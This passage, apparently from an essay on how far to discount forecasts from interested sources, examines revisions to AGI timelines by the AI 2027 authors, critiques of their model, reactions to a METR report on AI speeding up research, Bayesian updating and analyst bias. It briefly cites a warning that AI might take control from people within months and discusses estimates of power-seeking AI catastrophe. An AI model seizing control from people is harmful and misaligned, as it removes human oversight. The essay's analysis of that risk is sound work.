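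The table shows the median AGI dates of Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked at OpenAI from 2022 to 2024, and Eli Lifland, who built much of the forecasting model. Most of the dates come from AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). Both forecasters now define AGI as AI that can match or beat the best human experts at almost every kind of mental work, though some of the older forecasts used looser definitions.

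| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, when *AI 2027* appeared | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Kokotajlo and Lifland both moved to later dates during 2025. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) partly persuaded Kokotajlo. Ryan Greenblatt had thought that AI might make a very large jump in 2025, perhaps reaching a 50% time horizon of eight hours on METR's tasks by August. Instead, progress was only somewhat faster than before, with the time horizon doubling about every 135 days, compared with 185 days in 2024. Kokotajlo chose a later date because he had expected the trend to speed up more. Lifland moved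 from 2031 to 2033 after correcting errors in the model and learning that AI had slowed the programmers in METR's first experiment.

The timelines moved back towards earlier dates in 2026. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that new models had continued the fast trend, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from five and a half months to four. He also shortened the tasks he thought AI must be able to handle before it can replace a company's programmers, lowering the required 80% time horizon from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him so much. The forecasters also gave a little weight to researchers at AI companies who kept saying that AI would soon automate their work.

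The largest revision came in November 2026, after METR investigated how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR found AI was improving about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration, although Anthropic redacted part of METR's discussion of this point.

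*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher", meaning AI so good that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than work without it, would probably arrive in 2027. Three months earlier Kokotajlo, who had the earliest dates, had given this only a 50% chance of happening before 2029. The update also put the chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35% to 65%. These forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. The group had not applied this condition consistently before August, so some of the change in its forecasts may come from applying it consistently.

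### What the revisions can and cannot show

In 2025 the authors moved their dates later, which is evidence against the simplest accusation, that they say whatever attracts attention. Their organisation was famous for the year 2027 and had an obvious reason to stand by it. They published the new dates anyway, which brought headlines suggesting that they had been wrong.

The speed of AI progress has also surprised them. In August 2026, even Kokotajlo's version of their model gave less than a 4% chance to an acceleration as large as the one they now infer from METR's report. If METR is right, the group most often accused of predicting AI too soon underestimated its progress on this measure.

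But revisions in both directions don't rule out bias. A forecaster could respond sensibly to every new model and still always predict a date three years too early, just as the football fans learned all season and stayed too hopeful.

Either independent judgement or following the crowd could explain the revisions. Most of the forecasters FutureSearch tracked also moved their dates later during 2025, and everyone who changed a date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. They had all seen the same new models, but many of them read and talk to one another.

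A good forecaster should not be able to predict the direction of their own next revision. Someone who says 40% today and is sure they will say 60% next month already has enough reason to say 60%. Kokotajlo moved his forecast later four times between February 2025 and January 2026, then earlier three times by November. Runs like these suggest that he may react too slowly to evidence, though seven revisions are too few to be sure. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) similarly argues that many people in the community should have moved their dates months before METR's report. Reacting too slowly to evidence is a different fault from believing what one wants.

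Lifland's account of his own forecasts suggests that social influence may have affected them. In 2021 he discounted early dates for AGI because he thought people in AI safety were biased towards them or selected for believing them. His median was then 2060, and a year later he said that he had "badly underestimated" progress on two benchmarks. By mid-2024 his median was 2035. He no longer remembers exactly why it moved, but thinks it was partly because he had spent a lot of time with people who expected AGI sooner. They may have given him good arguments, or he may have adopted their dates just from being around them.

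Kokotajlo moved his median from 2029 to 2027 in the year he joined OpenAI, and the same two explanations apply. His shares in the company are a less likely cause. When he left in 2024, he refused to promise not to criticise OpenAI, although he expected to lose the shares by refusing, and his median stayed at 2027.

### Criticisms of the model

The most detailed criticism of the original model came in June 2025 from a physicist who writes under the name titotal. The model extrapolated METR's time horizons to the point where AI could replace a company's programmers. In one version, each doubling took 10% less time than the one before.

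If the first doubling takes five months, the second takes 4.5 and the third about four. The total for any number of doublings *n* is:

*Time in months = 50 × (1 − 0.9^n)*

The total time never exceeds 50 months, however large *n* becomes, so the model predicts an infinite time horizon after about four years. The starting point also makes little difference. Ten doublings take about 33 months and twenty take about 44, so AI that starts with a time horizon a thousand times shorter would reach the same goal only about 11 months later. If the doubling time stayed at five months, it would need another 50 months. Titotal thought there was too little evidence for a curve with such strong effects, and also pointed out that a graph the forecasters had posted on social media did not match the model's typical results.

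The authors apologised for the graph and dropped one of their arguments for the accelerating curve. They kept the curve as a possibility because AI that can match people on tasks of any length would in effect have an unlimited time horizon, so growth must speed up at some point. This is a good reason to expect acceleration eventually, but it doesn't help estimate when it will begin or how strong it will be. By August 2026 they were more critical of their own method. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that relying on time horizons had "huge weaknesses", partly because people disagreed so much about the shape of the curve.

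They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made them twice as fast, that the gain above normal speed was doubling every five months, and that companies could do without human programmers once the speedup reached twentyfold. The gain would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes just over four doublings and gives a date of about May 2028. Anthropic's employees had reported a fourfold speedup in April, and their answers over time implied a doubling time of about three and a half months. Those figures would bring the date forward to about the start of 2027. Kokotajlo chose slower growth, and so a later date, partly because Lifland and Greenblatt, friends whose judgement he respects, had the impression that the doubling time was longer.

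People choose the inputs to a model like this, so it can't remove bias. The authors acknowledged that they might have unconsciously picked values that confirmed their existing views. They tried to prevent this by choosing the values before looking at the results, though Lifland had seen the output of a simplified version.

The *AI 2027* authors were also slow to accept that one of their predictions had failed. *AI 2027* had predicted far more public concern about AI than was found by the survey they chose to measure it. Respondents to the AI Digest survey had also expected too much concern. The authors wondered whether they had picked a poor measure, since AI seemed to them much more prominent than a year before. A reader objected that people who work on AI mostly hear from others who care about it, and Kokotajlo agreed that outsiders should trust the survey over his impressions.

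### Reactions to METR's report

Like the shared trial report in the kidney example, METR's report on Anthropic reached forecasters with very different views at the same time. It also partly addresses Taylor's complaint about secrecy, since METR's staff could inspect evidence that the company would not publish. Mowshowitz asked why anyone had needed METR to confirm what the companies were already saying, and one good reason is that METR, unlike the companies, has no shares to sell.

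Tom Davidson, who studies the effects of AI automating AI research, said he had made a strong update towards shorter timelines. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) also thought it more likely that progress would keep accelerating after AI had taken over the research. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano warned that AI might take control from people within six to twelve months. Mowshowitz thought a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 was somewhat less than 50% likely, and worried that some people were overreacting.

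Karthik Tadepalli first wrote an explainer that largely endorsed METR's findings, and then had second thoughts. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, makes several objections to the AI Futures Project's conclusions:

- **The report covers AI research only.** People with late dates often accept that AI will automate AI research. They doubt that this leads quickly to AI that beats experts at everything else, where data may be harder to collect. METR's report has no evidence on that step.
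- **Computing power may explain much of the speedup.** A company whose researchers become more productive will want to give them more computers for experiments. In a model by Greenblatt, doubling the growth of this computing power would by itself make progress 1.24 times as fast.
- **The reported productivity gains are implausible.** Anthropic's staff said in informal polls that AI made them up to twelve times as fast. Tadepalli calculated that even a sevenfold gain would mean the company should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best models.

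He contrasted the last figure with a survey at OpenAI, where the typical researcher would give up 40% of the team's staff to keep the newest models. He took this to imply a gain of only about 1.3 times. But OpenAI had asked people to compare the newest models with GPT-5.2, an older model that was already useful, so 1.3 is too low for the total effect of AI.

The first objection is the strongest because it would hold even if METR's measurements were perfect. Lifland and colleagues had already conceded that employees' reports might be too optimistic, but thought it very unlikely that errors in their modelling would undermine the main conclusions.

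Tadepalli also called people's revisions "suspiciously asymmetric", and noted that some had posted about feeling physically ill when they read the report. The suspicion is reasonable, but the kidney test is hard to apply here because it requires two groups that start with the same information. Someone who already believed that automated research leads straight to superhuman AI should revise more after reading METR's report than someone who doubted it, even if both are impartial.

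### How hard alignment will be

Motivated reasoning may affect beliefs about how hard alignment is as well as beliefs about when AGI will arrive. Beliefs about difficulty are, if anything, harder to check than timelines. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein concluded that experts develop reliable intuitions when their subject has stable patterns, they get plenty of practice, and they quickly learn whether they were right. Nobody has yet tried to align an AI much more capable than people, so alignment researchers have no results to learn from.

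Knowledge and intelligence don't usually protect people from confirmation bias, the tendency to favour what one already believes. Taber and Lodge (2006) asked people to judge political arguments as objectively as they could. Those with the strongest opinions and the most knowledge spent 25% to 50% longer on arguments they disagreed with, and used most of the extra time to find fault with them. An alignment researcher who reads an opponent's essay very carefully could be doing the same.

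Small biases may also compound over a long chain of reasoning. A researcher chooses how to frame the problem, which evidence to read, how to judge it, what to remember and whom to trust. If each of these five steps favours the existing view by 10%, together they favour it by about 60%. These figures are an illustration, since nobody has measured the combined effect and a good critic may catch a mistake at any step.

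Framing alone can greatly change a forecast. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Joe Carlsmith listed six things that must all happen for AI to cause a catastrophe, and multiplied their probabilities to get about 5%, which he later raised to about 10%. Nate Soares of MIRI instead listed things that must all go right to avoid a catastrophe, and put the chance of catastrophe above 90%. Someone who gives each of six items a 60% probability would get about a 5% chance of catastrophe if the items are steps towards it, and about 95% if they are requirements for avoiding it. Carlsmith and Soares had detailed reasons for their numbers, and the format alone probably didn't mislead either of them, but it might mislead a newcomer who read only one.

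Motives could push beliefs about how hard alignment is either way. Someone who works at an AI company has a motive to believe that alignment is manageable, because otherwise the job may be doing terrible harm. Hope for a good future favours the same view. Someone known for warning about AI has a motive to believe that alignment is nearly impossible, as does anyone who takes pride in facing unpleasant facts.

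### Motives on both sides

Alexander's objection to Taylor therefore applies well beyond timelines. A critic can say that alignment researchers exaggerate the danger because their status depends on it, and the researchers can answer that AI companies play it down because of their profits. Similar accusations could be made just as easily in debates about nuclear war or climate change.

Taylor's best reply was that pressures on both sides can still differ in strength, and that people can try to estimate them. This is true, but estimating them requires evidence about the size of each effect, which neither her essay nor her critics provided.

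People's stakes do not reliably predict their timelines. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, brought Kokotajlo together with Ege Erdil, who co-founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work. Kokotajlo gave more than a 50% chance that AI's abilities would explode before 2029, leaving it more competent than any human expert. Erdil gave about 20%, and his median date for full automation was 2040. Erdil's company would benefit from rapid automation, while Kokotajlo feared AGI enough to risk his shares in OpenAI. A critic could have invented a motive for either man to give either forecast.

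## How far to discount a forecast from an interested source

The table compares the main groups of forecasters by their stakes, feedback and errors. "Feedback" is how quickly forecasters find out whether they were right, and the fourth column rates the quality of the evidence about each group's errors.

| Forecasters | Stake | Feedback | Quality of evidence | Direction of error | Best-supported explanation |
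|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Football fans | Pride, a few dollars | Weekly | Good | Too many wins for their own team | Desirability bias |
| Transhumanists | Their own survival | After decades | Poor | Too early on life expectancy, unsettled on AI | Selection, perhaps with some desirability bias |
| Bitcoin holders | Savings | Constant | Fair | Too high in 2021 | Selection and extrapolation from past gains |
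| AI company staff | Shares, careers | Months to years | Fair | Right about major discoveries, perhaps too high on time saved | Better information and selection |
| AI company leaders | Investment, recruits | Months to years | Poor | Too early on adoption | Little knowledge of adoption, perhaps a reporting incentive |
| International Energy Agency | Small, though critics disagree | Yearly | Good | Too little solar power | Assuming that fast growth would stop |
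| Superforecasters in 2022 | Small | Two to three years | Fair | Too slow on AI, too fast on climate technology | Caution about sudden change, for AI only |
| Alignment researchers | Careers, status, fear of AGI | Months for benchmarks, none yet for AGI | Poor | Mixed | None stands out |

Neither a small stake in the outcome nor frequent feedback reliably prevented errors. A listener can do better by asking how likely this particular source would be to make the same forecast if it were false.

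### Odds before and after a statement

Bayes' rule turns the answer into a probability. It uses odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4.

*Posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio*

The prior odds are the listener's odds that the claim is true before hearing the statement, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the statement if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false.

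Suppose an investor thinks there is a 20% chance that regulators will approve the artificial kidney by 2035. An engineer at the company developing it tells him it is coming "soon", meaning by then. He thinks there is a 95% chance she would say this if it were true. But she is hopeful and her employer needs money, so he thinks there is a 60% chance she would say it even if it were false. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 divided by 0.6, or about 1.58. This raises his odds from 1:4 to about 1.58:4, a probability of about 28%.

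A retired regulator has no stake in the kidney and knows less about it. The investor thinks the regulator would say "soon" with probability 60% if it were true and 15% if it were false. The likelihood ratio is therefore 4, so the same forecast from the regulator would bring the investor's probability to 50%.

| Source | Says "soon" if true | Says "soon" if false | Investor's probability after "soon" | After "not soon" |
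|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 95% | 60% | 28% | 3% |
| Retired regulator | 60% | 15% | 50% | 11% |

The engineer says "soon" so readily that her saying it is weak evidence, but for the same reason, "not soon" from her would be stronger evidence than "not soon" from the regulator. Her forecasts would be uninformative only if she were equally likely to say "soon" whether or not the technology was coming soon.

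The investor made up his percentages, but sometimes they can be calculated from records. *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), by the philosopher Alvin Goldman, describes a study of published reports on new cancer drugs. The conclusions were unfavourable in 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations but only 5% of those sponsored by drug companies.

Suppose the nonprofit-sponsored studies were always right and both groups studied equally good drugs. Of every hundred drugs, 62 would then deserve a neutral or favourable conclusion, but company-sponsored studies would give one to 95. Even if all 62 good drugs received one, so would 33 of the 38 bad ones, or 87%. Such a conclusion would therefore be at most 1.15 times as likely for a good drug as for a bad one (the likelihood ratio), which would raise a drug's chance of being good from 62% to no more than 65%. The ratio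 could be higher if companies mainly pay for studies of drugs that already look promising.

A biased source can still be the best one available if it knows enough. *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (Taggart, Loveday and Louis, 2026) simulated 10,000 products and five forecasters who predicted when each would fail. Each product's life was the sum of three random periods, which averaged three, two and one months. The forecasters' scores measure how far their stated probabilities were from what happened, in months, so lower is better.

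| What the forecaster knew | Mistake | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Only how long products last in general | None | 1.37 |
| The first period | None | 0.95 |
| The first two periods | None | 0.50 |
| The first two periods | Expected the last to be half as long as it was on average | 0.58 |
| The first two periods | Expected the last to be three times as long | 1.00 |

The fourth forecaster resembles an insider who knows a lot but predicts dates that are too early. She did better than both unbiased forecasters who knew less, and a listener who knew about her mistake could correct it and match the best score. The fifth forecaster's larger bias cancelled much of the benefit of knowing more. The simulation doesn't show how biased or well informed real insiders are, because those amounts were inputs.

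### Why ten members are not ten witnesses

Suppose ten members of the kidney association tell the investor "soon", and he thinks each is as biased as the engineer. If they had all judged the evidence separately, he could multiply his odds by 1.58 ten times, raising his probability from 20% to 96%. But if one member worked out the date and the other nine repeated it, he has heard only one opinion and should stay at 28%.

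Goldman argues that a second opinion adds evidence only if the second person is more likely to agree with the first when the first is right than when the first is wrong. How often they agree doesn't matter. A follower who repeats a leader's forecast date 40% of the time, whether or not it is correct, adds no more evidence than one who always repeats it. Followers can add evidence by studying separate data, or by checking the leader's reasons closely enough that they would have objected to bad ones.

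Real communities are usually somewhere in between. If each further member would agree with probability 90% when the claim is true and 80% when it is false, agreement from nine of them would raise the investor's estimate from 28% to 53%. This generously assumes that the ninth member's agreement adds as much evidence as the first's.

The philosopher David Coady replies in *When experts disagree* that Goldman's principle is not true in general, and that Goldman's formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption. Even under Goldman's formula, a follower's agreement can be evidence, because people choose whom to follow. The nine members' choice of expert is some evidence that the expert is reliable if they first compared several experts' past forecasts, but not if they chose the expert out of friendship.

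A small survey suggests that many people can rely on the same few forecasters. *Deference on AI timelines* reports an October 2022 survey in which 91 users of two forums, the EA Forum and LessWrong, said whose views on AI timelines they relied on most, second most and third most. The most common answers were themselves and Ajeya Cotra, who had written an influential forecasting report for Open Philanthropy. Each came up at least twice as often as any other answer. Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky came next, and everyone else was far behind.

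Anyone could answer the survey, so the respondents may not be typical. People may also overstate how much they think for themselves, and one commenter suggested calling the results a record of whom people claim to defer to. A listener who hears ten similar dates from this community should therefore ask where each came from. *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* gives examples of helpful answers, such as saying that you have no independent view and are using Cotra's.

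A company's spending can also seem to support its leaders' early dates for AGI without being independent evidence for them. Large technology companies planned to spend more than $300 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out that the companies investing most are often the ones that predict AGI soonest, so the spending and the forecasts partly reflect the same belief. Some companies may also be spending because they fear falling behind a competitor.

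### Correcting a date by past errors

The likelihood ratio works for a yes-or-no claim. When a source gives a date, a listener can shift that date by the source's average past error, or by only part of that error if the source has a short track record.

*Corrected date = stated date + n/(n + k) × average past error*

Here *n* is the number of the source's past forecasts that have resolved. The error is the actual date minus the predicted one, so it is positive when things arrived later than predicted. The constant *k* is the value of *n* at which the listener should apply half of the average error.

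To choose *k*, the listener has to separate luck from bias. Luck, such as a factory fire or a rival sharing its data, can make any forecast miss. Bias adds a similar error to every forecast from the same source. If luck typically moves a forecast by six years, and sources typically differ in bias by three years, *k* is 6²/3², or 4. When luck is larger relative to the differences in bias, *k* is larger and a few errors are weaker evidence that a source is biased.

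Suppose the kidney association's past milestones arrived five years late on average, and it now predicts approval in 2035.

| Resolved forecasts (n) | Share of the error to apply | Shift | Corrected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | None | 2035 |
| 1 | 20% | 1 year | 2036 |
| 4 | 50% | 2.5 years | Mid-2037 |
| 20 | 83% | 4.2 years | Early 2039 |

The formula treats a source with no record as unbiased. A listener who knows that associations like this one are usually three years too early can start from that figure instead. With four resolved forecasts, the association's own five-year error and the usual three-year error then get equal weight, so the listener moves the forecast four years later.

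Correcting a forecast by the source's past errors can mislead. If one regulator's strike delayed all four milestones, they are little more than one piece of evidence about the source. If a source's two-year forecasts came true a year late, its twenty-year forecast will probably be late by more than a year, so the ratio of actual to expected time may be a better correction than the delay in years. The past forecasts should also be of the same kind as the new one, since AI company leaders have been better at predicting what AI can do than how quickly people will adopt it.

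Interested sources usually have very few scored forecasts about distant dates. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* looked for old forecasts of ten years or more and found that many were too vague to score. Short-range records are easier to find. The annual State of AI Report has made 78 public predictions since 2018, each for the following twelve months, and has graded 69 of them itself. Readers should check those grades, but the record is good evidence about the report's one-year predictions and much weaker evidence about forecasts for the 2040s.

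For AGI, *n* is zero, so a listener has to start from a guess about the whole group's bias, and that guess can make the forecast worse. About a decade ago, AI Impacts judged that selection made AI experts' dates too early, apparently by decades, and AGI researchers' dates even more so. Adding twenty years to the AGI researchers' median of 2033 would have given 2053. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that Metaculus's median for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. Metaculus uses an easier definition than many, and AGI could still arrive late, but so far the researchers' original median looks better than the corrected one.

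### Records scored too early

A source's average error can be wrong if someone calculates it before all the results are in. Suppose thirty people guess when the first artificial kidney will arrive. Their guesses spread evenly from 2025 to 2055, and it will in fact arrive in 2040. In 2032, only the guesses for 2032 or earlier have come due, and all of them were too early. The guesses for after 2040 will turn out to be too late, but they haven't failed yet. Anyone who scores the group at that point will conclude that it always predicts too soon, although its average guess was exactly right.

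A familiar argument about AI is that past predictions failed, so present ones will too. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* criticises Armstrong and Sotala for a version of it. They had found that failed predictions allowed about as much time for AI to arrive as predictions in general, and inferred that recent ones probably had the same flaws. To show why this doesn't follow, AI Impacts imagines people who always divide their predictions equally between ten, twenty and thirty years ahead. If they predict in 1980, 1990 and 2000, then by 2010 three groups of ten-year predictions have come due, but only two groups of twenty-year ones and one of thirty-year ones. Ten-year predictions make up half of the failures, although they were only a third of all the predictions made.

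Failed predictions should therefore give shorter waits than predictions in general. If the waits are the same, the older predictions must have differed from the newer ones, so the failures are weaker evidence about the newer ones than Armstrong and Sotala thought. AI Impacts still counts the similar waits before and after 2000 as some evidence against the newer predictions.

It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and judge forecasters too cautious. Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, shows that they look that way when the record includes only events that have already happened. In 2008 the US Geological Survey published probabilities of large earthquakes in California over the following thirty years. It gave less than a 10% chance to one above magnitude 6.7 in an area where a magnitude 7.1 earthquake struck in 2019. Most of the other earthquakes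 it considered unlikely haven't happened, but nobody can mark those forecasts correct until 2038, so for now the 2019 earthquake makes the survey look too cautious.

Lehmann simulated a forecaster who knew the exact probability of each of 100,000 events. Until every deadline had passed, even this forecaster's probabilities looked too low. The same thing happened with real forecasts on Metaculus. Of 2,018 questions with known outcomes in August 2024, only 35 had deadlines still to come, such as whether the Taliban would capture the presidential palace in Kabul by September 2026. Including those 35 made events seem 1.47 percentage points more frequent relative to the forecasts.

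The 2022 tournament's question about Olympiad gold has the same weakness, because it could resolve by 2025 only if AI had won gold by then. Similar questions about technologies that still don't exist would be missing from the record, which may make the forecasters look somewhat more pessimistic than they were.

Lehmann recommends counting only forecasts whose deadlines have passed, whether or not the event happened. That wouldn't work for the thirty people's guesses about the kidney, because each person gave only a single date. It is better to ask every forecaster for a probability for each year, as Lehmann also recommends, and then score them all up to the same year.

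Taggart and colleagues explain how to assess forecasters fairly without waiting until 2035 or 2050. One method adds up the Brier scores for each year up to the cut-off, with a lower total being better. Suppose an optimist gives the kidney a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2026, 20% by the end of 2027 and 40% by the end of 2028, while a sceptic gives 2%, 5% and 10%. If it hasn't arrived by then, the optimist scores 0.21 and the sceptic 0.01. If it arrives during 2028, the optimist scores 0.41 and the sceptic 0.81.

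Taggart and colleagues also prove that this method can score medians and ranges fairly, but not average dates, because an average depends on how far past the cut-off the latest outcomes might fall.

### How investors discount stock analysts

Researchers can measure both the bias of stock analysts and how well investors allow for it, because analysts have a clear conflict of interest and have made thousands of recommendations whose outcomes are known. Analysts advise investors to buy, hold or sell a company's shares, and favourable advice brings their firms more trading business and keeps the company's managers friendly. "Affiliated" analysts have another motive, because they work for a bank that has handled the sale of the company's shares or bonds, or hopes to.

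*Are Investors Naive About Incentives?* (Malmendier and Shanthikumar, 2004) examines American stock recommendations from 1993 to 2002. Fewer than 5% advised selling. On a scale where 3 means "hold", 4 means "buy" and 5 means "strong buy", unaffiliated analysts averaged 3.76 and affiliated ones about 4 or more.

The researchers then looked at how investors traded in the two days after a recommendation. They treated trades above $50,000 as coming mostly from institutions, such as pension funds, and trades below $20,000 as coming mostly from individuals. The table gives the reactions to unaffiliated analysts.

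| Recommendation | Large traders | Small traders |
|---|---|---|
| Strong buy | Bought | Bought, about twice as strongly |
| Buy | No clear reaction | Bought |
| Hold | Sold | No clear reaction |
| Sell or strong sell | Sold | Sold |

Large traders treated every favourable rating as about one step lower than stated, and lower still when the analyst was affiliated. Small traders took favourable ratings literally whether or not the analyst was affiliated. They might not have known which analysts were affiliated, but that can't explain why they ignored the general shortage of "sell" ratings.

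Over a year, a portfolio that followed affiliated analysts' recommendations literally did 17.8% worse than expected given the market's performance, compared with 4.5% worse for one that followed unaffiliated analysts. Buying only on "strong buy" and selling on everything else reduced these shortfalls to 3.9% and 2.5%. *Analyze this* (W. P. Carey School of Business, 2006) describes another study, of more than 50,000 reports, in which larger traders also tended to make more money from analysts' advice than smaller ones.

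The large traders could correct for the analysts' bias without knowing its cause. Malmendier and Shanthikumar point out that analysts may sincerely overrate companies because they tend to choose to cover the ones they like. Advice that is one step too favourable needs the same correction whether the cause is this selection effect or a reporting incentive. The cause matters more for predicting whether the bias will last.

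A change in an analyst's stock rating can be more useful than the rating itself. Large traders sold when an analyst lowered a rating to "hold", but hardly reacted when an analyst raised one to "hold". If a source is always too optimistic by the same amount, the bias cancels out when a listener compares its new forecast with its old one. Similarly, changes in the dates that AI company leaders predict may be more informative than the dates themselves. The comparison is less reliable if the source's incentive has also changed, for example because the company is about to sell shares.

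The more analysts followed a company, the more favourable the affiliated ones became, so competition between analysts didn't remove the bias. Competition for investors may not make AI companies more careful about dates either.

The comparison with AI is limited because no one has a similar record of AGI forecasts and their outcomes. Institutions could learn to lower a rating by one step because they could compare many thousands of ratings with what happened within a year or so.

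### When readers can check the argument

Some people object that an author's motives or shareholdings stop mattering once readers can judge every step of the argument. This is true of a mathematical proof that a computer has checked, and mostly true of titotal's criticism of the *AI 2027* model, because anyone could recalculate how little the starting point affected the date.

Forecasts rarely allow such a complete check. Goldman notes that outsiders can't assess much of an expert's case and struggle to judge how strongly the evidence supports the conclusion. Some of the evidence may be secret, like the parts of METR's report that Anthropic redacted.

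Accurate evidence can still mislead readers if it is incomplete. If the developer of an artificial kidney runs twenty animal tests and accurately describes only the best three, readers can confirm all three and still be too hopeful, because they haven't seen the other seventeen. The developer's motive is a good reason to ask how many tests there were, though it doesn't make the three results false.

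Goldman suggests that outsiders who can't follow a technical dispute can still watch whether each expert answers the other's evidence. If one keeps doing so and gets no answers in return, that is some sign of greater expertise. Quick and polished replies are a much weaker sign, since people can learn to give them without knowing more.

The investor should therefore give less weight to the engineer's motives as he checks more of her evidence. If she shows him all her test results and he understands them, he should revise his forecast based on them. He shouldn't then revise it again because she said "soon", unless she knows something the results leave out.

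### Discounting as an excuse

Discounting could also give people a respectable excuse to dismiss forecasts they dislike, since a critic can find a motive behind almost any forecast. Goldman makes a narrower recommendation, which is to trust the less biased of two experts when there is excellent evidence of bias in one, none in the other, and nothing else to go on.

Bias can make a source's statement worthless, but bias alone doesn't make it evidence for the opposite. If the investor lowers his probability from 20% to 5% after hearing the engineer say "soon", he is assuming that she is more likely to say it when it is false than when it is true. Her owning shares doesn't justify that assumption.

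Readers could still cheat by choosing convenient probabilities. Writing the probabilities down before hearing the forecast helps, as does using the same standard for a source with the opposite view. If readers give an AI company's chief executive a likelihood ratio close to 1 and a sceptical professor a ratio of 4, they should be able to name the past forecasts that justify the difference. Applying that standard to the 2022 tournament would have meant discounting the superforecasters' AI forecasts, even though they had little stake in the outcome.

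Without a track record, honest people will choose different numbers, but this may matter less than they expect. If the investor thinks the engineer would wrongly say "soon" 40% of the time, instead of 60%, her statement raises his estimate from 20% to 37%. If he thinks she would wrongly say it 90% of the time, his estimate rises only to 21%. A second investor who starts at 50% and uses the original numbers ends at 61%. The two investors disagree mostly about the kidney, and they would learn more by comparing their evidence about it than by arguing over the engineer's motives.

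## How alignment researchers can check their own forecasts

An alignment researcher who wants to correct her own forecast has to estimate how readily she would say the technology was coming soon even if it weren't. An investor can estimate this about a hopeful engineer, but most people are bad at estimating it about themselves.

### Why knowing about a bias does not remove it

Pronin, Lin and Ross, in *The Bias Blind Spot*, asked 91 Stanford students to compare themselves with the average student on six traits, such as dependability and selfishness. 79 of them rated themselves better than average. The researchers then explained that 70% to 80% of people do this, and asked how the most accurate and objective measures would rate them. Only 24% of the 79 expected a less flattering result. Another 63% thought their ratings had been accurate and 13% thought they had been too modest, though it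 isn't possible that nearly all of them were right.

Pronin (2007) identified two main reasons why people notice bias in others more readily than in themselves. They look for their own bias by examining their thoughts, although bias mostly works unconsciously. They also feel that they see the world as it is, so they assume that anyone who sees it differently must be biased.

Part of the bias blind spot may come from how researchers ask about it. Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2022), in *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot*, found the blind spot again in two experiments with 1,057 people. They pointed out that the questionnaires first tell participants that people in general show a bias. This gives participants a reason to rate the average person as biased, but no information about themselves in particular. That is a good objection to studies that compare ratings of oneself and others,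 but it doesn't explain why the Stanford students denied a bias they had just shown. Intelligence doesn't clearly protect people from the blind spot. Of two earlier studies that Mandel and colleagues review, one found larger blind spots among people with higher test scores, and the other found little relationship.

Scientists tend to see less bias in their own research than in other people's. In *Biases in ecological research*, Zvereva and Kozlov (2021) surveyed 301 ecologists, who were seven times as likely to call the effect of bias "negligible" in their own studies as in other studies in their field. Senior scientists said this about their own work twice as often as their juniors did, although they knew of fewer kinds of bias. Zvereva and Kozlov also describe a study in which researchers deliberately tried to estimate insect damage to plants without bias. Their estimates were still much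 higher than those made under true blinding, which hides the expected result from the person measuring and isn't possible for anyone forecasting AGI.

People admit to some faults. The students Pronin and colleagues surveyed thought they were at least as prone as their classmates to procrastination and the planning fallacy, probably because a missed deadline makes both hard to deny. An error in a forecast of when AGI will arrive may take decades to become that obvious.

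A simple technique may help people notice their own bias. Wang and Jeon found that people stopped seeing more bias in others than in themselves when they made predictions about both together (*Bias in bias recognition*, 2020). A researcher could therefore ask how far off a typical person with her job, friends and shares would be, and assume that the answer applies to her, though she would still have to correct the forecast.

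### Listing reasons for being wrong

The best-tested correction is to make people look for evidence against their own side. Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, gave 98 business students the same 27 pages about a motorcycle accident and randomly assigned each to be the plaintiff, who wanted $100,000, or the defendant. Everyone predicted what a judge had awarded, with a reward for accuracy. Each pair then had thirty minutes to settle, and paid legal fees for every five minutes they took. Before predicting, the students in about half the pairs had to list the weaknesses in their own case.

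| | Other pairs | Pairs who listed weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff's prediction minus defendant's, on average | $21,783 | $4,676 |
| Pairs that failed to settle | 35% | 4% |
| Average legal costs | $27,308 | $13,478 |

The instructions also warned students that people overlook the weaknesses in their own case, but the warning probably wasn't what helped. In earlier experiments with the same case, the researchers told people about the bias without asking for a list, and this had no effect. Those participants expected the bias to affect their opponents but not themselves.

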